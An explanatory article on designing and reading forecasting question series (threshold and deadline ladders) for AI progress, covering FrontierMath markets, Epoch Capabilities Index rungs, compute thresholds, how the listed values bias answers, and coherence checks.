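# Threshold ladders and question series for tracking AI progress

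## What threshold ladders and question series are

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen or what value a quantity will take, and it comes with rules for deciding the answer. On prediction markets, people trade contracts whose payout depends on the outcome. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, they submit probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. A question series is a set of logically linked questions, such as the same test with several pass marks or the same event with several deadlines. Forecasters use these series to track AI because they want to know how far it will progress and how soon, and a single yes-or-no question gives little information about either.

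Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025) pays out if an AI model scores 90% or more on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. The main source for settling the market is Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark. In mid-May 2026 a Yes share cost about 23 cents, implying roughly a 23% chance.

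A market price of 23 cents on a score of 90% or more by the end of the year is consistent with quite different beliefs. Traders might expect the best score to be around 85%, give or take seven points, which puts the chance of 90% or more at a little under one in four. Or they might expect models to stall near 50%, with a 23% chance of a breakthrough that carries a model past 90%. The price would be the same, but a score of 86% in December would be unsurprising on the first view and astonishing on the second. The price also doesn't show what traders thought about 2027.

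### Four families of linked questions

A threshold ladder is a set of questions asking whether one metric will reach each of several values by the same date. Each question is a rung. *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold, contains a ladder in a slightly different form. Traders assign probabilities to brackets (50–60%, 60–70% and so on) for the best score by the end of 2026 on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Adding the probabilities of all brackets from a threshold upward gives the probability of reaching that threshold.

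A deadline ladder is a set of questions about the same event with different deadlines. Accrue's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025?* lists a contract with the same wording as Polymarket's except for its deadline, 31 December 2025, so the two contracts make a ladder with two rungs. The term comes from *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a study of Polymarket prices that draws mainly on wars and other geopolitical events.

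A repeated question is asked in the same words at regular intervals, usually every year. Real series often depart from this pattern. Manifold's 2025 question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* was about the best score at the end of that year. The best model had scored 6.25% when the market opened. The market's eleven traders put half of the probability on a score between 10% and 20%. The 2026 edition covers the same test under stricter rules, which say an AI system's computing may not cost more than the wages of a human solving the same problems. The change in rules could therefore account for part of any difference between the two years' forecasts.

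The fourth family, the milestone chain, consists of date questions about events that should happen in a known order. FrontierMath scores are a very short example because the record cannot pass 90% before it passes 80%, though one model may clear both on the same day. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >80% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* stood at 45% in April 2026, and Polymarket's probability for the 90% mark was 23% a month later, so the two are at least in the right order. Arithmetic guarantees the order of these milestones, but most chains of interest rest on judgement. For example, many people expect AI systems to match skilled programmers before they match skilled researchers, though that order is not logically necessary.

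Metaculus uses "question series" for any themed collection of questions without a prize pool. The broader sense, which covers all four families, is more useful for studying how the answers relate to each other.

### From separate answers to a distribution

The answers to a threshold ladder trace a cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that a quantity ends up at or below each value. Adding up the probabilities of Manifold's brackets for the Tier 4 record produces one. The table shows the result for May 2026 alongside the same market's prices from February. Because each bracket includes its lower edge, the second column gives the probability of a score strictly below the threshold.

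| Tier 4 score | Chance the record is below it, May | Chance the record reaches it, May | Chance the record reaches it, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 99% | 99% |
| 40% | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| 50% | 12% | 88% | 84% |
| 60% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 70% | 57% | 43% | 35% |
| 80% | 84% | 16% | 13% |
| 90% | 96% | 4% | 4% |

The median is the value with half of the probability on each side. In May, 27% of the probability lay below a score of 60% and 57% lay below a score of 70%, so the median is between those two scores. If the probability is spread evenly between them, the median is about 68%. Other quantiles work the same way. A quarter of the probability lies below the 25% quantile, here about 59%, and three quarters lies below the 75% quantile, about 77%.

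As the last column shows, the chance of a score of 90% or more did not change between February and May. Over the same three months, the chance of reaching 60% rose from 61% to 73%, and the median rose from about 64% to about 68%. Someone who followed only the 90% rung would have missed that traders had come to expect higher scores.

Some platforms ask for a whole probability distribution instead of a separate probability for each threshold. Fifteen forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) with a distribution, and their combined forecast had a median of 65.7%, with half of the probability between 52% and 78.5%. Forecasts of dates can also be summarized by a median. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that Manifold traders thought artificial general intelligence was equally likely to arrive before or after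 2036, which makes 2036 the median date.

A distribution can be wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, in a range that Manifold traders had given a 4% chance in May. One such result does not show that 4% was an unreasonable estimate, and Epoch AI had corrected the test in the meantime. But the ladder shows how large the surprise was, because the score was about thirty points above the traders' median.

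### Reading a price as a probability

A Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% expects the share to pay 30 cents on average, and so expects to gain by buying at 23 cents and lose by buying at 35. Such trades push the price towards what traders collectively believe. Fan and colleagues note, however, that the price equals the implied probability only if traders are risk-neutral and one ignores the time value of money.

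Risk neutrality means that traders care only about their average gain. A programmer who buys Yes shares in AI progress as insurance against losing work may pay more than the odds justify. The time value of money matters most for unlikely events with distant deadlines. Suppose a Yes share costs 4 cents and a trader is certain the event will not happen. The trader can buy a No share for 96 cents and collect a dollar at the deadline, but if that is a year away, the return is about 4%, perhaps no better than a savings account. The price may then stay at 4 cents even though hardly anyone thinks the event is that likely.

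The displayed probability can also hide a gap between buying and selling prices. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* showed a 65.5% probability of a valuation between $1.50 trillion and $1.75 trillion. A Yes share in that bracket cost 68.3 cents and a No share cost 37.3 cents. Buying No at 37.3 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 62.7 cents, so the prices support a range of probabilities from 62.7% to 68.3%, and the displayed 65.5% is the midpoint.

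FrontierMath's 90% market was also small. The tracker Struct's record of it, *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?*, lists 189 traders and about $6,400 of liquidity (money available to trade against). Over about ten days in May, Yes shares traded between about 19 and 24 cents. A fair reading of that price is a probability of about a fifth to a quarter, and the second digit of 23% deserves little weight.

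Traders bet on how a contract will settle, which may differ from what its title suggests. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, June 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace. The same problem applies to AI contracts. Polymarket's FrontierMath rule refers to "the FrontierMath Exam" without specifying a tier or version. On 11 May 2026, two days before the 23-cent reading, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If the answer key is wrong for more than a tenth of a test, even a model that solves every problem correctly will score below 90%. The price must therefore have reflected traders' guesses about whether Epoch AI would repair the test in time, as well as their beliefs about the models.

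### Thresholds and deadlines as one table

Threshold ladders and deadline ladders look like different instruments. For one important class of quantities they are two ways of cutting the same object. A record metric is a quantity that can only stay level or rise, such as the best score any model has achieved so far. Write M(t) for the record at date t, and T(x) for the first date on which the record reaches the value x. Then

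T(x) ≤ t exactly when M(t) ≥ x.

The argument takes two steps. If the record reached x on or before date t, it cannot have fallen since, so it still stands at x or higher on date t. Conversely, if the record stands at x or higher on date t, some model must have reached x by then. "The threshold is reached by the date" and "the record at the date is at least the threshold" are the same event under two descriptions, and the same event can have only one probability:

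P(T(x) ≤ t) = P(M(t) ≥ x).

With invented numbers for an imaginary benchmark, the whole set of probabilities fits in a small table.

| Record reaches | by end of year 1 | by end of year 2 | by end of year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| 90% | 20% | 45% | 65% |

Each column is a threshold ladder and gives a distribution over scores at one date. In the middle column, the median record lies between 80% and 90%, because the record has a 65% chance of reaching 80% and a 45% chance of reaching 90%. Each row is a deadline ladder and gives a distribution over arrival dates. The median date for a score of 90% falls during year 3. The 45% figure is part of both ladders, so someone with forecasts of the record for several years can work out when a given score should arrive without asking about dates. The forecasts are inconsistent if any probability falls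 from left to right or rises from top to bottom.

The identity applies only to questions about the same event, and questions with similar titles may describe different events. Manifold's rules for the 2026 Tier 4 market let the person who settles it count a model released in 2026 but tested after the new year. A deadline contract that required a published score by 31 December would exclude that model. Two questions' prices can be compared only if their eligibility rules, sources and cut-off times match.

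Only half of the argument holds for metrics that can fall. If a company's market value passes $2 trillion in March but is $1.6 trillion at the end of December, it has reached the threshold by the end of the year but is no longer there. Reaching a value by some date is always at least as probable as being at or above it on that date. The two are equivalent again for a question about the highest value so far.

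Even a record score can fall if a leaderboard removes an entry or the test changes. A leaderboard may delete an entry after finding that the model had seen the answers in training, and Manifold's rules allow scores to be disqualified on that ground. Tests can also be revised. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the revision of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems across the four tiers and removed another 12, which left 338. A score of 60% on the old version isn't equivalent to 60% on the new one, so a threshold reached in April may have to be reached again.

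Forecasting sites have handled such changes in different ways. Manifold had written into its Tier 4 question that an updated test of comparable difficulty would take over from the old one. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 item in Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, while the other benchmarks in the group received ordinary numerical answers. (On Metaculus, annulment is for cases in which a key assumption of the question has failed.)

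Composite indices change less noticeably. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI fits the scale to all of the data together, so a model's value may change slightly when results for other models are added. In September 2026, Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November put it at 169. A question with a threshold of 168 would have had different answers in the two months, whether the increase came from new tests of the model or from refitting the scale.

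### A short history

Deadline ladders are older than the current interest in AI. In 2002 and 2003 the exchange Tradesports listed contracts with several expiry dates, each of which paid out if Saddam Hussein had lost power in Iraq by its date. The difference between the prices for two dates gave the probability that he would lose power between those dates.

Metaculus applied the idea of many linked time-frames to AI in *Forecasting AI Progress*, a tournament that ran in 2020 and 2021. Entrants had to answer every question to qualify for a prize, including long-range questions that would resolve only after the organisers had paid the prizes and that had no effect on the rankings. The organisers wanted forecasts over many time-frames so that they could study how accuracy changes the further ahead people forecast.

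Question groups, which put related questions on one page, followed on 17 February 2022. *Question Groups* (christian, 2022) gives consistency as a main reason for them, because forecasters who see their answers for successive dates in sequence can check that they make sense together, for instance that the distributions widen further into the future. Fan graphs, added on 19 July 2022, show such a group as a single time series. The layout helps forecasters to be consistent but does not force them to be. Metaculus scores each question in a group independently, and its community forecasts for mutually exclusive outcomes need not add up to 100%.

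Ladders are routine on today's markets, and some are very long. Polymarket listed 63 deadlines in 2026 for the question of when the United States would strike Iran. Fan and colleagues found 338 deadline ladders among Polymarket's geopolitical markets, and the ladders' prices carried far more information about whether events would happen than about when. The FrontierMath questions are more scattered. The 80% mark, the 90% mark and the Tier 4 brackets are split between two sites with different rules and different kinds of money, so anyone who wants the full table of probabilities has to piece it together.

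## Choosing the metric, the thresholds and the dates

Fixing one metric, one set of rules and one set of rungs at the start makes a new ladder easier for later readers to use. The writer usually chooses the final date first, because it depends on what the forecast is for. For example, a regulator whose rules take effect in 2028 needs a ladder that reaches 2028. The writer then picks a metric that will still separate strong models from weaker ones on that date, estimates how high it could be by then, sets rungs across that range and beyond it, and finally chooses the intermediate deadlines.

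### A metric that lasts until the final deadline

Humanity's Last Exam is a test of expert-level questions from many disciplines. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If someone had written a ladder in early 2025 with a rung at every ten points from 10% to 90%, seven of the nine rungs would have been settled in less than two years. Only the rungs at 80% and 90% would still have been worth asking about.

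The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam, have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it. That result can't extend the old series, because both the questions and the model are different. A forecasting question that says only "Humanity's Last Exam" could also lead to a dispute over which set counts and whether scores with tools are allowed.

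According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a way to estimate how long a particular test will last. Epoch AI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability in index points, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the slope, which is larger when scores rise more steeply with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

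The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. The first two rows of the table are Epoch AI's own figures. The last two are the formula's results for the November 2026 record index value of 174 and for a plausible record at the end of 2027.

| Index value of the model | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
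| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 174 | 91% | 99.8% |
| 190 | 97% | 99.99% |

ARC-AGI is a better test than WeirdML between 140 and 150 on the capability index, where its score rises by 47 percentage points. It is useless between 174 and 190, where its score rises by about a quarter of a percentage point. A model needs to gain roughly 13 index points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and 35 to do so on WeirdML. The record index score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so ARC-AGI stays useful in that range for around eleven months and WeirdML for about two and a half years.

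The same formula can help pick a test for a given date. If the best models at the end of 2027 are near 190, they would score near the middle of the range on a test with a difficulty of 190. Today's best model, at 174, should score about 22% on it if the slope is shallow and about 3% if it is steep. A capped benchmark on which the best current model already scores 60% is a poor choice for a ladder that has to last another year.

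Open scales, such as the Epoch index and METR's time horizon, have no maximum score. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, devised the time horizon to measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Both scales still depend on hard enough tests. Epoch AI gives a model an index value only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model that passed almost everything would have no value until harder benchmarks arrived. Measuring a time horizon of a month requires tasks that take people about a month, and such tasks are slow and expensive to produce. METR says the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

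The units of an open scale may also change. Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, but says it may revisit those anchors as new models and benchmarks come in. It has also changed its statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. A ladder on the index should name the web page that will supply the answer and the date it will be read, and should state in advance what happens if Epoch AI moves the anchors.

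Even a durable metric may not measure what its readers care about. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. A reader who wants to know about jobs would need a second ladder, built on a metric closer to paid work.

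### Spacing the rungs

Rungs work best at equal intervals on a scale where progress is roughly steady. Epoch AI designed its index to make a ten-point gain equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so rungs every four or five points make sense there. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead grows by multiplication. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites average growth of four to five times a year over the past decade.

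At a growth rate of 4.5 times a year, compute takes about five and a half months to go from 1 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 operations, and less than four weeks to go from 9 × 10^26 to 10 × 10^26. Most of the questions in a ladder with rungs at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 × 10^26 would therefore fall in the last few months. Logarithmic spacing avoids this by making each rung the same multiple of the one before. At that pace, rungs at 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 are about a year and a half apart, and rungs at half-steps (10^26, 3 × 10^26, 10^27) are about nine months apart. Rungs for time horizons should also be spaced this way, for example at one, two, four and eight days.

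Percentage scores need a third kind of spacing, in equal steps of log-odds, the logarithm of the share of marks won divided by the share lost. Under Epoch AI's formula, these are equal steps in capability. Scores of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% are equally spaced in this way. At the recent pace, each step equals about five index points, or four and a half months, on a test as steep as ARC-AGI, and about fourteen points, or a year, on one as shallow as WeirdML. The next equal step after 90% is a little over 96%, although faulty questions may make a perfect score impossible.

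The range of thresholds should come from a forecast of the metric, even a rough one, and the outermost rungs should lie outside the forecast range. A rung that everyone puts at 99% or 1% usually adds little, but it becomes useful when the forecast is wrong. If Manifold's highest bracket for FrontierMath Tier 4 had been "70% or more", GPT-6 Astra's score of 98% would have looked like an outcome with a 43% chance instead of a 4% chance.

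### Compute thresholds

Compute ladders matter mostly because laws and regulations use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in early 2025, used 10^26. A regulator choosing such a threshold wants to know how many models will exceed it, and Kumar and Manning tried to forecast this number.

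They first project the total computing power used for AI, which grows at a median rate of 4.1x a year. They then assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, they divide that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They repeat these steps 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. The table gives the median number of models above each threshold by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

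| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| 10^28 | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

These counts can also be read as a ladder for the single largest model. A median of two models above 10^27 by the end of 2026 means the simulated chance of at least one is 50% or more, and the lower bound of zero means it is no higher than about 95%. For 10^28 by the end of 2027, the upper bound is zero, so the chance is at most about 5%. This makes a 10^28 rung nearly pointless for 2027, though it is worth including for 2028.

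Kumar and Manning tested their forecasting model on 2020 to 2023 and found that its 90% intervals contained every actual count. But they had taken the pattern of model sizes and other inputs from the same years, so the result is weak evidence that the intervals for 2027 are reliable. The growth rate also depends on their judgement, because they gave one source's figure of 3.4 times a year three times the weight of another's figure of 6.3. They expect their medians to be too low, especially for thresholds far below the largest models, because the underlying database covers only notable models.

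A larger difficulty is that outsiders often don't know how much compute a model took. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that people generally overestimate the figure. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also acknowledged that laboratories usually keep such numbers secret for competitive reasons.

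*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives an idea of the size of the errors. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the announcement, Nesov worked through what a quarter of that figure would imply. That difference is more than half a step on a ladder of powers of ten, and here it would move the models from above the 10^26 rung to below it. Nesov also pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since the wording was "most" models.

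A question about compute therefore needs a rule for settling it without the true number. Question writers can use a published estimate, such as Epoch AI's, though forecasters are then partly predicting the estimator's methods. They can count only models whose makers disclose a figure, which will miss many models. Or they can appoint a panel to estimate the figure, which costs money and reduces trust. Under any of these rules, errors of a factor of four make half-steps hard to justify, even where they would suit the pace of growth. The question should also state whether compute used after pretraining counts. Anthropic's figure includes it, according to backslashN.

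Another option is a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one that counts every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models will meet that definition each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number of models above 10^25 FLOP keeps rising. A moving threshold stays informative from one edition to the next, but it requires an estimate of the compute used in the largest training run, the figure companies guard most closely.

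Compute is also a weaker guide to ability than it used to seem. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. Compute ladders are still useful for estimating how many models a law will cover, but the Epoch index is a better choice for estimating what the models will be able to do.

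### A ladder for the Epoch index at the end of 2027

For the question "What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index value of any model released by 31 December 2027?", the starting point is the record of 174, which Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI also fitted a straight line to the records set since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. The line rises by 14 points a year, compared with about 6 points a year before reasoning models.

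There are two natural ways to extend the trend. Adding 14 points a year to the record for the nearly fourteen months to the end of 2027 gives 190. Continuing the fitted line gives 184, because in mid-November the line was at 168, 6 points below the record. The first method is better if Fable 5.2 is a sign that the trend has moved up, and the second is better if it was a lucky jump ahead of an unchanged trend. Epoch AI drew the line from data of 1 September, and its listed value for GPT-6 Astra rose by three points between September and November, so some of the 6-point gap may come from a shift in the scale.

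Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for mid-November ran from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record is almost exactly at its upper edge. The interval for the end of 2026 runs from 166 to 176. If the intervals keep widening at the same rate, the one for the end of 2027 would be roughly 179 to 193. These intervals account for error in the index and scatter around the trend line, but not for a change in the line's slope, so a ladder should extend well past them.

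The trend could bend upwards. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at 13 of OpenAI's base models and found that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. It doesn't convert neatly into index points. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. But a sevenfold speedup in one measure of progress is a good reason not to stop the ladder at 194. Anthropic also has an unreleased model from November that scores well above Fable 5.2 on the company's own measure of general capability,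 according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

There are also reasons to include low rungs. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are better able to understand and monitor their models. If companies did that, or kept their strongest models for internal use, the public record could rise slowly while capabilities inside the companies rose fast. The question writer therefore has to specify whether unreleased models count, and in this example they don't.

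The seven rungs below cover that range. The middle column shows how fast the record would have to rise from 174 to reach each rung by the deadline.

| Rung | Points per year needed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 178 | 3.5 | Slower than before reasoning models |
| 182 | 7 | Slightly faster than before reasoning models |
| 186 | 10.5 | Just above the continued trend line |
| 190 | 14 | Recent pace, starting from the November record |
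| 194 | 17.5 | A quarter faster than the recent pace |
| 200 | 23 | About 60% faster |
| 210 | 31.5 | More than twice as fast |

The top rung is high to allow for another acceleration in progress. The rate rose from 6 to 14 points a year when reasoning models arrived. Another acceleration by the same factor, starting immediately, would take the record to about 211.

If the rungs were less than four points apart, the answers would depend partly on measurement error. In Epoch AI's data of 1 September, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, which then held the record, was 159.3 to 165.8, or about three points either side of the estimate. Four points is also a meaningful amount of progress. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relationship still held, going from 174 to 190 would mean about three doublings, or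 tasks about eight times as long.

Once the rungs are set, the deadlines can be spaced to match the recent pace of progress. The trend line gains 3.5 points in three months, so with quarterly deadlines the expected record rises nearly one rung between deadlines. Monthly deadlines would add little. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models has 13 entries between September 2024 and June 2026, an average of one every 53 days, and in many months the record would not have moved. Four quarterly deadlines and seven rungs already make 28 questions. A small group of forecasters could answer the questions for all seven rungs for December 2027 and only the middle three for June, which would still give an early check on their judgement.

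The rules also have to cover models released just before a deadline, since Epoch AI needs time to collect at least four suitable benchmark scores. One solution is to count every model released by the deadline and use its value as listed a month later. The grace period should be the same for every deadline so that the answers can be compared in one table.

### How the listed values change the answers

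So far the ladder has been treated as a neutral measuring instrument, with beliefs on one side and rungs on the other. In practice the values that a question lists affect what people answer. The clearest evidence about AI comes from a survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. One question concerned the date when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. (A similar question about occupations drew much later dates.)

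Grace and colleagues asked a random half of the respondents for the probability that the machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Each respondent kept the same question format throughout the survey. Because the split was random, the two groups should have given about the same answers on average if the format made no difference.

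Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published the raw medians, before any curve fitting.

| Years from 2023 | Probability, group with fixed probabilities | Probability, group with fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | – |
| 10 | – | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | – | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | – |

The median respondent put a 50% chance 20 years away in one format and 40 years away in the fixed-years format. The time until a 10% chance also doubled, from 5 years to 10. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues report 17 and 34 years for a 50% chance, which is the same ratio. Fixed years also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the effect is not limited to one sample.

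The effect also appears in narrower questions, such as Adamczewski's example of when machines could do the work of a retail salesperson. Respondents who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave a median of 50% for 2043. Among those who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, about 85% named 2043 or earlier for a 50% chance.

Nobody has established why this happens. Asking for the year by which an event is 90% likely may suggest that it will almost certainly happen eventually. Asking about 10, 20 and 40 years may suggest that those are sensible dates to spread probability over. In the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote that they did not know which format was more accurate and gave the two equal weight.

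Deadline ladders use fixed dates, so the median date they imply may be later than the date the same people would give if asked directly. The size of this gap in other settings is uncertain because the survey's respondents were looking decades ahead with no money at stake, while traders on a benchmark contract look months ahead and can see recent scores. The survey also varied dates and probabilities but not the set of score thresholds.

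Research outside AI fills part of that gap. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that when people divide probability among a list of categories, their answers lean towards equal shares, so splitting a range into more categories raises its total probability. They called this partition dependence and attributed it to people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little for what they know. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

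A simple formula shows how this could affect an AI ladder. Suppose a forecaster gives weight w to equal shares and the rest to an actual belief p. If k of the N brackets lie in a range, the reported probability for that range is

w × k/N + (1 − w) × p.

Suppose the forecaster believes that the Epoch index has a 10% chance of reaching 200 by the end of 2027, and that w is 0.3, a value invented for illustration. With six brackets, one of which is "200 or more", the formula gives a reported chance of 12% for that bracket. If the designer splits it into three, making eight brackets in all, the reported chance of 200 or more rises to 18%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

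Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How Psychological Framing Affects Economic Market Prices in the Lab and Field*, found that this bias persists in market prices, even though traders who notice it can profit. They ran a laboratory market and a field experiment lasting several weeks on basketball and football results, and in both, prices depended on how the organisers had divided up the outcomes. Prices from markets in economic statistics and horse races showed a similar pattern, but other explanations are possible because those markets lacked random assignment.

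None of those markets concerned AI. The bias probably carries over, because Fox and Clemen found it strongest where people know least, and few people know much about the best model of 2028. Its size on an AI market is unknown.

Separate yes-or-no rungs avoid part of the problem, since adding a rung doesn't change the number of possible answers to the others. But they may create a different bias. If people start from equal shares for yes and no, their answers will lean towards 50%, and the formula turns a believed 10% into a stated 22%. This would most distort the rungs far out in the tail, which a ladder needs to cover surprising outcomes.

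### Remedies and their costs

The designer can choose brackets that are about equally likely according to the best available forecast. A pull towards equal shares then distorts answers little, because equal shares are already close to the forecast. For the Epoch index, this would mean narrow brackets around 184 to 190 and wide ones at the ends. However, anyone who disagrees with the designer's forecast gets pulled towards it. The wide end brackets also give less information about extreme outcomes, such as whether a record above 200 would be nearer 201 or 220.

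Question writers can measure the bias directly by running two versions with different rungs and assigning forecasters to them at random. If the two groups give different chances of reaching 190, the difference indicates how much the list of values matters. This takes twice as many people for the same precision. AI Impacts could split its sample because it had thousands of respondents. Splitting a market with fewer than 200 traders, like Polymarket's on FrontierMath, would leave even less money behind each price.

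Asking for a whole distribution avoids listing thresholds. Forecasters may still take hints from the ends of the scale on the screen, so the scale should extend far beyond the expected range. Drawing a distribution is also harder than answering yes or no, and it gives traders no simple contract to buy. Leaving values open does not guarantee a neutral answer either. In the AI Impacts survey, the group given fixed probabilities could name any year, and its answers were no more obviously right than the other group's.

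When a survey has used two question formats, publishing both sets of answers lets readers see how firm the forecast is. Adamczewski argues that people will quote a single headline anyway, and recommends merging the answers into one distribution and reporting at least two points on it, such as the dates for a 20% and an 80% chance, instead of only the median year. Merging gives a usable answer, but it hides the fact that the format alone moved the median by twenty years.

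The last remedy is to keep the same rungs from one edition to the next. Any bias from the list should then stay roughly constant, so a change in the answers is more likely to reflect a change in what forecasters believe. But fixed rungs go out of date, as the 2025 ladder on Humanity's Last Exam would have done. A designer can state at the start when new rungs will be added, for example one ten points above the top rung whenever the record comes within ten points of that rung. If the rungs are yes-or-no questions, the older ones continue unchanged. If they are brackets, the designer has to split the top bracket while people already hold positions in it, and the split may itself raise the probability that forecasters assign to a high score.

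## Checking linked answers for contradictions and repairing them

Even when a ladder is well designed, a forecaster's answers can contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.60 that AI will reach a milestone by the end of years 1, 2, 3 and 4. A milestone reached by the end of year 2 has also been reached by the end of year 3, so the third probability shouldn't be lower than the second.

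### What a coherent ladder requires

A set of probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. This means the probabilities in a deadline ladder never fall as the deadline moves later, and those in a threshold ladder never rise as the threshold gets harder. Both rules are called monotonicity.

The difference between neighbouring rungs is the probability of an outcome between them. In the example, the probability of reaching the milestone is 0.20 in year 1, 0.15 in year 2, −0.05 in year 3 and 0.30 in year 4, which leaves 0.40 for a later date or never. The five numbers add up to one, but the year 3 figure is impossible because a probability can't be negative. Forecasters who assign probabilities to brackets directly can't make this mistake, though their probabilities can add up to more or less than 100%.

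For a record metric, the two monotonicity rules are also enough to guarantee that at least one probability distribution matches a whole table of thresholds and dates. One such distribution comes from drawing a single random number between 0 and 1 and having the record reach a threshold by a date exactly when the number is no larger than the table's entry for that pair. Each entry then has the right probability, and the record never falls, because the entries never fall from one date to the next. For a metric that can fall, such as a company's market value, only the threshold rule applies.

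### Why a contradiction is always an error

Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that probabilities are coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures how incoherent a set of answers is by the size of the largest such profit. This measure doesn't depend on outcomes, so it works for questions about 2035 as well as for questions about next week.

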